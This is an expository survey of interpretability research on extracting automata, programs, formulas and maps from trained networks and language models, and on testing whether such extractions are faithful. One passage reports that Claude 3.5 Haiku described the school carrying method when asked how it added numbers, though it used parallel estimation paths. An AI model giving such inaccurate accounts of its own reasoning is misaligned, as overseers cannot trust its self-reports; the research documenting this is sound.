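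As they stand, the editing experiments can't show whether the network keeps a full board or computes only enough of it to determine the legal moves. Lee and colleagues kept only edits that changed the set of legal moves, so they tested discs that the network should track in either case. If the network computes only part of the board, probes should make more mistakes on discs that affect no legal move, whereas if it keeps a full board, they should be about as accurate on those discs as on the rest.

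## Can a network's rules be written out as a program or a map?

The rules recovered from the Othello network consisted of thousands of local conditions. For simpler discrete tasks, the whole law may fit into a few lines of code or a small diagram called a finite automaton. An automaton has a fixed list of states and, for each state and each possible input, an arrow to the next state. It accepts a sequence of inputs if following the arrows leads to a final state marked as accepting. The walker on a line of five positions is an automaton with five states.

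Much of the early work used recurrent neural networks (RNNs), including LSTMs. Their memory is a list of continuous numbers, so the difficulty is deciding which lists count as the same state. A method from 1996 divided the range of each number into intervals and treated each combination of intervals as a state. Even with only two intervals per number, a memory of 50 numbers has 2⁵⁰ possible states.

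### Learning an automaton from questions

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) avoids this explosion with L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a given string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the network and, if it doesn't, returns a string on which they differ.

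*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) explains L* using strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. Suppose a network accepts only these strings. It accepts the empty string and rejects "a" and "b". After a few more queries, L* proposes an automaton with two states, one accepting and one rejecting. This automaton wrongly rejects "bb", so L* adds a test to its table that checks whether the network accepts a string after a "b" is added to the end. The test separates the state after "a" from the state after "b". The next automaton has three states and wrongly accepts "aba", which leads to another test and a fourth state.

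| String so far | Nothing follows | "b" follows | "a" follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject | reject |
| a | reject | reject | accept |
| b | reject | accept | reject |
| ab | reject | reject | reject |

Two histories lead to the same state if every continuation gives the same result after both. Each row is different, so the automaton needs four states, one for each combination of odd and even counts.

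Membership queries only require running the network. Equivalence queries are harder because there are infinitely many strings. To answer them, Weiss and colleagues compared the automaton L* proposed with a second, rougher one, which they built by dividing the network's memory into regions, starting with just one. Whenever the two automata classified a string differently, the researchers ran the network on it. The result showed either that the string was a counterexample to L*'s automaton or that a region needed splitting. Every counterexample is therefore genuine, but the network may still differ from both automata even when they match each other.

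The method took under two seconds to find the correct automaton for each of seven small benchmark languages, including the one above. In 36 of 54 harder experiments with randomly generated languages, it recovered the exact language used for training.

### When the network only approximates an automaton

Weiss and colleagues also trained networks to recognise balanced parentheses. No finite automaton can do this at every depth, because it would need a separate state for each number of open parentheses. L* produced a series of automata that were correct up to some depth, and each counterexample raised the depth by one. The search then found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the network had made no mistakes on about 44,600 training strings.

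A network trained to recognise simple email addresses did worse. It scored 100% on its training and test sets but accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. L* cannot treat such a mistake as noise, so it adds states to reproduce it. After three minutes it had proposed a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance. The extraction produced no law, but it showed that the network had not learned the intended one.

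da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, handle nesting by extracting grammars that can match brackets to any depth. Their method needs only the network's yes-or-no answers, so it also works on transformers. It replaces the search through the network's memory with random tests. To check its i-th proposal, it draws

n = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

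examples, where ε is the tolerated rate of disagreement and δ is the tolerated risk of approving a grammar that exceeds it. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first proposal needs 369 tests and the tenth needs 993. The guarantee covers only the distribution that supplies the tests, and rare errors can slip through. In the email experiment, random sampling found none of the mistakes that the search inside the network had revealed.

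An earlier version of this grammar method assumed without checking that the network rejected every unbalanced string, so its short grammar looked perfect. Da Silva and Yovine checked and found that a transformer trained on brackets accepted some unbalanced strings, which the short grammar had missed. The automaton grew from 2 states to as many as 53, while the grammar for balanced strings stayed the same.

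Another successor, *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), works from recorded runs instead of queries and allows infinitely many possible inputs, such as lists of decimal numbers.

### From a network's memory to Python

L* mostly describes what a network outputs. MIPS, the method in *Opening the AI black box*, works from the network's memory and produces a Python program. It has five steps:

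1. **Train a small network.** MIPS searches for the smallest recurrent network that makes no errors on 65,536 test examples.
2. **Simplify its weights.** As with the force messages, an invertible matrix can transform the memory without changing the outputs. MIPS uses this freedom to make as many weights as possible simple, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. **Find the code.** The memory's values often form tight clusters, which MIPS tries to read as whole numbers or bits. If one memory value takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the values are 1.5 × (1, 2, 4, 5) + 0.2 and the network is storing 1, 2, 4 and 5.
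4. **Tabulate the transitions.** For each stored state and input, MIPS records the next state and the output.
5. **Fit a formula.** It searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table exactly and inserts it into a Python loop.

In one task, the network adds two binary numbers, receiving one digit of each at a time. Its memory forms four clusters, which MIPS reads as two bits, an output digit and a carry. The full transition table reduces to four cases:

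| Old carry plus the two input digits | Output digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The resulting program is the addition method taught in school, and its developers formally proved that it adds any two binary numbers. Because its variables correspond to clusters in the network's memory, the program matches both the network's answers and its state after every digit. The program does not describe how the weights compute each step.

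The simplification in step 2 makes programs much easier to read. When MIPS skipped this step for a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, it produced a program full of constants such as 198 and 483. With the step, the program stored the last five numbers and added them.

#### Successes and failures

The benchmark had 62 tasks, all of which a recurrent network could learn perfectly. MIPS solved 32 and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model current in January 2024, solved 30 when given examples and three attempts. Both solved 19 of the tasks, MIPS alone solved 13, and neither solved another 19. Language models have improved so much since then that we can infer little about today's models from this comparison. The more lasting result is that MIPS extracted a correct program from about half of these perfectly trained networks.

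One of the tasks that only MIPS solved is named after Newton's law of gravity but contains no inverse-square law. The program takes a number that sets the force, adds the force to a velocity, and adds the velocity to a position.

MIPS sometimes failed because of a few wrong entries in the transition table. These appeared when the clusters were slightly blurred, and the search for an exact formula then found nothing, even where a person could see the rule. Other networks did not use a discrete code. For example, networks that found the most frequent number in a list kept a continuous quantity, which MIPS could not represent. MIPS extracted running addition modulo 3, where only the remainder after division by 3 counts, but not modulo 4 through 8.

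### Addition on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out by hand how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. It represents the numbers as angles, much as a clock represents hours.

An ordinary clock, which adds modulo 12, gives smaller numbers. Each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle: (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.866, 0.5) for 5. Trigonometric identities then give the cosine and sine of the sum:

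cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

These belong to an angle of 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network scores each candidate answer c by the cosine of the difference between c's angle and 60°. The score is 1 for c = 2, 0.866 for 1 and 3, and −1 for 8.

With 113 numbers on the circle, a single clock would barely separate the right answer, which would score 1, from its closest rival, which would score 0.998. The network therefore uses five clocks, whose hands move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places out of 113 for each step of 1. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 on the first clock but only about 1.4 in total, because the other four clocks together add only about 0.4.

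Written as a law, the score for candidate c is

Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k takes the five values and αₖ is the weight of each clock. This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Interventions support it too: removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced its error by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with short trigonometric formulas, and accuracy did not change. So the formula has both behavioural and explanatory support. It also predicts the correct sums slightly better than the network does, which means that it leaves out some of the network's own noise.

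*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) notes that some networks add using a different algorithm, known as the Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a common description of these algorithms.

### Programs from transformers

The analysis of modular addition took a lot of manual work. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) automates much of that work for small transformers trained in the ordinary way. RASP is a programming language whose basic operations resemble a transformer's, such as selecting earlier positions and combining their contents. If one rescaling step in the transformer is close enough to linear, the method can translate the whole network into a program with the same outputs. That program can be enormous, so the method then deletes every part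 that makes little difference to the predictions.

For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. The shorter program averages over all the characters to get their frequencies and picks the largest. MIPS had failed on similar tasks because the networks used continuous quantities, which RASP programs of this kind can represent.

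Extraction succeeded only for networks that also worked on longer inputs. The researchers trained networks on strings shorter than 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. They could extract a program for all eight algorithmic tasks on which some network passed this test, for 9 of the 14 formal languages on which networks passed, and for none of the six tasks and languages on which networks failed. This fits the idea that networks generalise to longer inputs when they have learned a short program, although the researchers could not extract programs from five of the networks that generalised.

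These programs are less exact than they look. Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of inputs, so a successful program can leave errors on up to 10% of inputs unexplained. A line of code can also contain a large table of numbers. In the program for sorting a list, a person has to inspect such a table to see that it selects the next larger number.

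Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, instead changed the network to make extraction easier. In their Discrete Transformer, attention learns to copy a single earlier value, and each small subnetwork usually takes only two inputs, so PySR can find its formula. The method did about as well as MIPS on the tasks both were tested on and also handled continuous values. But like the graph networks for forces, it can't be applied to a network already trained in the usual way.

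Language models can now do some of this reading. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of a network that plays a small version of the video game Breakout. The models could analyse the weights with Python but not run the network. Within about six minutes, each had written a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both programs predict where the ball will land and move the paddle there, ignoring the bricks.

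This network was unusually easy to read because Astra had written its weights directly, without training. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, and its units worked as on/off switches. Trained networks are usually less tidy. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra could tell from the weights where objects were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked.

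### A map with impossible streets

Sometimes a law is most naturally written as a map. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, each given as a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. An automaton for the same task has about 21 million states, one for each pair of current intersection and destination, so the map states the law far more briefly.

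The researchers trained separate networks on shortest routes, on slightly altered shortest routes and on random walks. Nearly 100% of each network's top predictions were legal turns. The researchers then generated 6,400 routes with the random-walk network and drew the map they implied, using real streets wherever possible and adding new ones only when a route required them. The map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers.

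Random errors did not explain these streets. When the researchers changed turns at random in correct routes, at the same rate as the network's errors, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

They also tested the networks on the principle behind the L* table, which is that two routes to the same intersection should allow the same continuations if they have the same destination. The random-walk network scored only 0.50 out of 1 on this compression test, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05. Forced detours also caused problems in practice, particularly for the networks trained on shortest routes.

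The reconstructed map was based only on the network's outputs. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's activations and found a much better map. They could read the current intersection from the best layer with 99.7% accuracy. When they changed the encoded intersection, the next turn changed to suit the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they used random intersections.

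They also found evidence of streets. When they inserted the code for an intersection and gave the network a legal turn, the code for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6% of streets. A linear probe identified the correct next intersection for 89.2% of moves from intersections it had not seen in training. These results are evidence for the transition rule δ as well as for the state, although the map has gaps by both measures.

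The network can have a good map and still produce impossible streets because it stores more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping directions. When the signal for the current position weakens, the code for another intersection can become the strongest, and the network outputs a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's location. This happens mostly on long routes that are still far from their destination, which were common in the test but very rare in training. These errors come from failures to track position, unlike the random changes in the 2024 control.

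Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which removed about two thirds of the failures. Success on routes with detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of position therefore explains the impossible streets better than it explains the other problems.

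Only the random-walk network has the better map. The table combines the 2026 measurements of the three networks' activations with the 2024 detour tests, in which the researchers forced the turn that the network gave the lowest probability.

| Training routes | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns forced | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | Next intersections found by probe |
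|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 6% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Altered shortest | 96% | 4% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The 2024 conclusion that the first two networks give good directions without having a good map still looks right. For the third, Manhattan's street map describes what the network stores fairly accurately, but it does not predict the network's illegal turns. To predict those, a description would also have to include how the network loses track of its position.

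## How much of a language model can be replaced by readable formulas?

A network trained on Manhattan routes has one task, whose underlying law is a map, but no single set of rules covers the vast number of tasks a language model performs. Researchers therefore replace one part of the language model at a time with something readable and measure how well the model still works. They have tried this with single neurons, a whole layer, and the vectors (lists of activations) that record the input.

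### Words and their positions

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks store a sentence by combining each word with its position and then adding up the resulting vectors. If networks added up only the word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector, because addition ignores order. The paper calls the elements of a structure fillers and the positions roles. In "cats chase dogs", the filler "cats" has the role of subject, and in the fraction 3/7, the filler 7 has the role of denominator.

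A tensor product representation turns such pairs into numbers. Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. Their tensor product, f ⊗ r, is a grid containing every number in f multiplied by every number in r. The grids for all the pairs are added together, a matrix W converts the total into a vector of the length the network uses, and a fixed vector b shifts the result:

vector = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

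For a two-letter example, let A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and let the roles be first = (1, 1) and second = (1, −1). The slashes in the table separate the two rows of each grid.

| Step | The list AB | The list BA |
|---|---|---|
| First letter ⊗ first | 1, 1 / 0, 0 | 0, 0 / 1, 1 |
| Second letter ⊗ second | 0, 0 / 1, −1 | 1, −1 / 0, 0 |
| Sum | 1, 1 / 1, −1 | 1, −1 / 1, 1 |

The two lists now have different grids, and simple arithmetic recovers the letters. In the grid for AB, averaging the two numbers in each row gives (1, 0), which is A, and taking half their difference gives (0, 1), which is B.

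W then mixes the four numbers. If one row of W is (2, 0, 1, 3) and the matching entry of b is 0.5, the corresponding activation is 2 + 0 + 1 − 3 + 0.5 = 0.5 for AB and 6.5 for BA. Neither looks like a letter or a position, but a later layer can undo the mixing if W loses no information. McCoy and colleagues use their formula to generate the activations, whereas the formula fitted to Othello boards, which also used tensor products, read the board from the activations.

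### The substitution test

The DISCOVER method is easiest to follow on a small recurrent network that reverses lists of letters. The network's encoder turns a list such as Q M Z into a single vector, and its decoder turns that vector into Z M Q. The researchers adjust f, r, W and b until the formula's vectors are as close as possible to the encoder's. Then they give the decoder the formula's vectors instead of the encoder's and count how often the whole output is correct.

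They have to choose the roles in advance. The table shows five choices for the letter M in the list Q M Z C.

| Type of role | Role of M |
|---|---|
| Left to right | second |
| Right to left | third from last |
| Bidirectional | one letter before it, two after |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z |
| No structure | present |

McCoy and colleagues tested all five on four kinds of network, each trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. With bidirectional roles, the average accuracy after substitution was 97.3% in the worst of the 12 combinations and above 99% in the rest. The neighbour roles did worse, although there are 729 of them and only 21 bidirectional roles, which suggests that the bidirectional formula didn't fit well just because it was flexible. The formula without structure did badly on these tasks, but it worked fairly well for networks trained to sort letters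 alphabetically, which doesn't require knowing their original order.

The formula is easier to read than the encoder but not shorter. Going by the published sizes, the formula for the recurrent network has about 26,600 adjustable numbers, while the encoder it replaces has only about 15,000. The formula is easier to read because each letter makes a separate contribution, which a reader can examine without considering the rest of the list.

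### Seven language models

McCoy and colleagues next applied the method to seven language models, including Gemma-3-27b, Qwen3-14b and Llama-3.1-8b. These models produce a vector for every word at every layer, so the researchers first studied the vector for the full stop, where information about the whole sentence could collect. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then gave that network the formula's vector instead.

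For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", reconstruction was perfect with both the real vectors and the formula's. For lists of three to five nouns, the formula's vectors did about as well as the real ones, which typically allowed word-for-word reconstruction more than 85% of the time. For sentences with more varied grammar, the formula's vectors did better. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy was 96% with the formula's vectors, compared with 71% with the real ones.

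McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's vectors follow the formula imperfectly, and that the formula removes noise from a structure the reconstructing network has learned to use. This is plausible, and the formula for modular addition also slightly outperformed its network. If so, however, the formula does not account for whatever makes the real vectors harder to decode. Bidirectional roles also worked better than roles based on grammar, which suggests that the vector at the full stop mainly encodes word order.

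A newly trained network did the reconstructing, so these results don't show that the language models themselves use the structure. The next experiment tests whether they do.

### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar

The researchers tested GPT-OSS on six tasks: arithmetic with small whole numbers, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in three ways (into the passive, the present tense and a question). For each task, they replaced the model's own vectors for the varying part of the input, at every word and layer, and let the model answer from the replacements.

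The best formulas were based on the assumption that each word's vector records that word and all the earlier ones, each with a role specific to the task. In code, one role was "second letter in the list assigned to x". With vectors computed from these formulas, GPT-OSS was nearly as accurate as with its own. The largest average gap was 2.36%, in arithmetic.

The test counted correct answers, not answers that matched those of the unaltered model. The unaltered GPT-OSS solved only 76% of the syllogisms, so a formula could preserve that score while changing which ones the model gets wrong.

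#### Moving a word to another role

Because the formula is a sum, researchers can subtract the term for one filler in one role and add a different term. To move "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted its contribution as an adjective of the object and added its contribution as an adjective of the subject. If GPT-OSS uses these roles, it should respond as if the input were "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

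| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change one number in a sum, such as 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. Editing only the vectors of the word in question worked almost as well for changing a filler, but much less well for changing a role. The model therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's own vectors and to spread information about structure over the vectors of many words.

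#### Pairs the formula has not seen

The formula might still amount to a list of memorised pairs, with unrelated vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". To check, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs while fitting it. In the letter experiments, for example, they fitted the formula without any sequences that had C in third place, although the network had been given some.

If the network stored each pair separately, the formula would have no basis for predicting the missing ones. With n missing pairs, it could do no better than assign the leftover letters to the leftover places at random, which would get them all right with probability 1/n!, or one in six for three pairs. The formulas did much better than this for nearly all the small networks and for all seven language models. For GPT-OSS, they did so on every task except arithmetic.

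The researchers also tried the test on networks they had built by hand. The formula predicted missing pairs when the network combined fillers and roles systematically and failed when it did not.

### What the formula leaves out

McCoy and colleagues say their formula describes how a representation is organised, not how the network produces it, and they don't claim that the network computes tensor products. Several other proposed ways of combining fillers and roles are special cases of the same formula, so a good fit can't show which one a network uses. The formula can also fit well while including distinctions the network doesn't make, because bidirectional roles could reproduce left-to-right ones perfectly.

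The researchers' choice of roles matters even more. Before the formula can generate a vector for a line of code, a separate procedure written by the researchers has to work out which letter belongs to which variable, so part of the understanding of the input comes from them. They chose tasks with a known structure for this reason, and an earlier version of the method could learn roles itself. But ordinary text has no agreed list of roles, and the sentences in these experiments came from templates.

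The part of the network that uses the vectors also remains a network. Arithmetic shows how much that part has to do. Let v(x, y) be the formula's vector when the two numbers to be multiplied are x and y. Since each number makes a separate contribution,

v(1, 1) − v(1, 0) − v(0, 1) + v(0, 0) = 0.

The same combination of products is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so no linear function of the formula's vectors can give the product. GPT-OSS still found the right answer nearly as often as before, so the part the researchers left unchanged must have done the multiplication. In terms of world models, they replaced the map φ from the input to a record of the state, but not the rules the model applies to that record.

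### How language models do arithmetic

Those rules may be long. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) traced how several language models answer simple arithmetic questions and found a small set of important neurons, each of which follows a rough rule. Some respond when one of the numbers in the question lies in a certain range. Others respond when the answer lies in a certain range or leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. For 47 + 38, one neuron might raise the scores of answers from 80 to 90 and another the scores of answers ending in 5, and only 85 fits both patterns.

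The researchers concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" instead of a general algorithm or a memorised table. As evidence, they showed that switching off one type of neuron hurt the models most on questions to which that type applied. This resembles the Othello network, in which many local rules combine to produce a legal move.

Later studies found more structure in how language models add. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat at intervals such as 10 and 100. The paper proposes that the models add numbers by combining angles, much like the network that learned addition modulo 113. This is compatible with the bag of heuristics, because a neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 could be detecting a position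 on the circle that repeats every 10.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the answer and the other worked out its last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. A model's own explanation can therefore describe a correct method of addition that the model did not use.

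None of these studies reduced a model's arithmetic to a program as short as the one MIPS extracted for binary addition. But the heuristics describe individual neurons in readable terms, which raises the question of whether such descriptions could replace the neurons.

### Rewriting a layer in English

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried to replace part of a language model with plain sentences. They chose Pythia-160M, a small model, and worked on its sixth layer, in the block that expands and then shrinks the activations. Since neurons in such blocks often seemed to respond to unrelated things, they first trained a transcoder, a wider network that imitates the block with 32,768 units, only 32 of which are active at a time. The rewriting then had four steps:

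1. A language model looked at passages in which a unit was active and wrote a one-sentence explanation.
2. Another language model, Llama 3 8B, read the explanation and a new passage and rated from 0 to 10 how active the unit should be.
3. The researchers rescaled the ratings so that their distribution matched that of real activations.
4. They put the predicted activations into the model and measured how well it predicted the next word.

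The transcoder alone reduced Pythia's performance to that of a version trained on a quarter of the data. Replacing all the transcoder's units with predictions from the explanatory sentences reduced it further, to the level of training on 10–15% of the data. Setting the transcoder's output to zero was about as bad, so the explanations contributed almost nothing in this test. Similarly, in SymTorch's layer replacements, using formulas for a single block was only slightly better than removing the block.

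The explanations failed mainly because they were too vague. If the predictor wrongly activated only 1% of the inactive units, it would add about 330 false activations to the 32 true ones. Its actual error rate was about 20%, which implies more than 6,500 false activations. Rescaling removed most of these but also many of the true ones. The rewritten model did beat deletion when Paulo and Belrose rescaled with the real distribution instead of an estimate from 10,000 examples. They expect that 100,000 examples would give similar results, but they lacked the resources to test this.

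DISCOVER succeeded where this attempt failed, but it had two advantages. Its task was easier because it dealt with a few sentence templates and a small vocabulary, while Pythia had to continue passages from a huge and varied collection of text. DISCOVER's formulas also contain fitted numbers, which can be as precise as the data allow, whereas a sentence such as "activates on legal terms" doesn't specify how strongly the unit responds or where its category ends.

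### Are individual neurons already readable?

Many researchers believed in superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron, so they trained a second network, such as a transcoder, to separate them. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this preliminary step had been mostly unnecessary and that the field had misread the original evidence, some of which came from Cammarata's own work.

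That evidence concerned InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which looked like arbitrary packing. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape found in both. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements and the same size and data. Smaller versions also kept unrelated things separate but used broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger version had several for different kinds.

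The essay reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, which treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Some jobs can look unrelated unless you know how they developed. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how weak an activation is counted and on what is considered a single job.

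#### Predicting neurons from descriptions

Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), reports firmer measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to only a few of its many subnetworks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen subnetworks to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

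AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because even a vague description would rule out most random text. When a neuron was switched off, predictions of its strong activations based only on its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This is a much better result than Paulo and Belrose's, but it measures the effect of restoring a neuron, whereas they replaced all the units in a transcoder at once and let the errors accumulate.

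#### Replies and independent evidence

The summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting also covers several critics. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, lead author of the modular addition study, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda also objected that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata has agreed that some readers took the claims too far and that the importance of combinations of neurons remains an open question.

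Other researchers have found support for parts of the case. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders, another kind of network trained to untangle activations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps with a question about password-cracking software and another about the Gospels. These uses seem unrelated, but in both the neuron adds the name John, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

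*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that something like superposition probably occurs in the activations passed between layers, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, the neurons could be readable even if the activations passed between layers are not.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token when their loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons per token, but a smaller share of their total.

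| Model family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's reported share also excluded a subnetwork that is always active. With that subnetwork included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons instead of 7.8%.

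These counts show that describing every neuron would still leave us far from a readable law. Even if each neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect one-sentence description, explaining how the model chose a single token could take 286,000 sentences, plus a description of the connections between the neurons. To shorten that explanation, researchers would need to find neurons that follow a common rule, the way a few lines of code cover every square of an Othello board. The counts don't refute Cammarata's claim about what individual neurons do, and inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90% figure.

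## How can one tell that a network uses the extracted law?

Every network makes errors, and they provide a first check on an extracted formula. Suppose a formula is within 0.1% of the true value and the network it came from is 4% off. The formula and the network must then differ by at least 3.9%, so the formula describes the world and not the network. A faithful formula would also be about 4% off, in the same direction and on the same inputs. In general, if t is the true value, n the network's output and s the formula's, then

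|n − s| ≥ | |t − n| − |t − s| |.

*Bias Inheritance in Neural-Symbolic Discovery of Constitutive Closures Under Function-Class Mismatch* (Liang, Tao and Liu, 2026) uses this inequality to explain an experimental result. The researchers studied an equation for a substance that spreads and reacts, in which the rates of spreading and reaction were unknown functions. They trained a network to learn both functions from simulated data, then fitted a short formula to each learned function. The formulas' error was about as large as the network's, whether the data were clean, noisy or sparse. Liang and colleagues treat this as a drawback because they want the true functions, but a formula meant to describe the network should reproduce its errors.

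Comparing the signed errors of the network and the formula on each input is safer than relying on the ratio of their error sizes, because a ratio of one doesn't show that the two agree. If the network's output is 4% too high and the formula's is 4% too low, the ratio is one, but the outputs differ by 8% of the true value.

Several laws described earlier fail this test. The dark-matter formula, the equations for the Lorenz system and the law of gravitation from solar-system data all predicted better than the networks they came from.

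Predicting a network's errors still tests only its outputs, and the test is hard to apply when the network is almost always right. The table lists four further tests, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | The probe learned the answers by itself | The network may hold the information without using it |
| Agreement outside the training range | The formula fits only the range where it was fitted | Another computation may give the same outputs |
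| Substitution | The formula lacks something the rest of the network needs | The original part may have worked differently |
| Intervention | The output doesn't depend on the quantity | The change may work through a pathway the network doesn't normally use |

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Since these tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

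| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise their tags.

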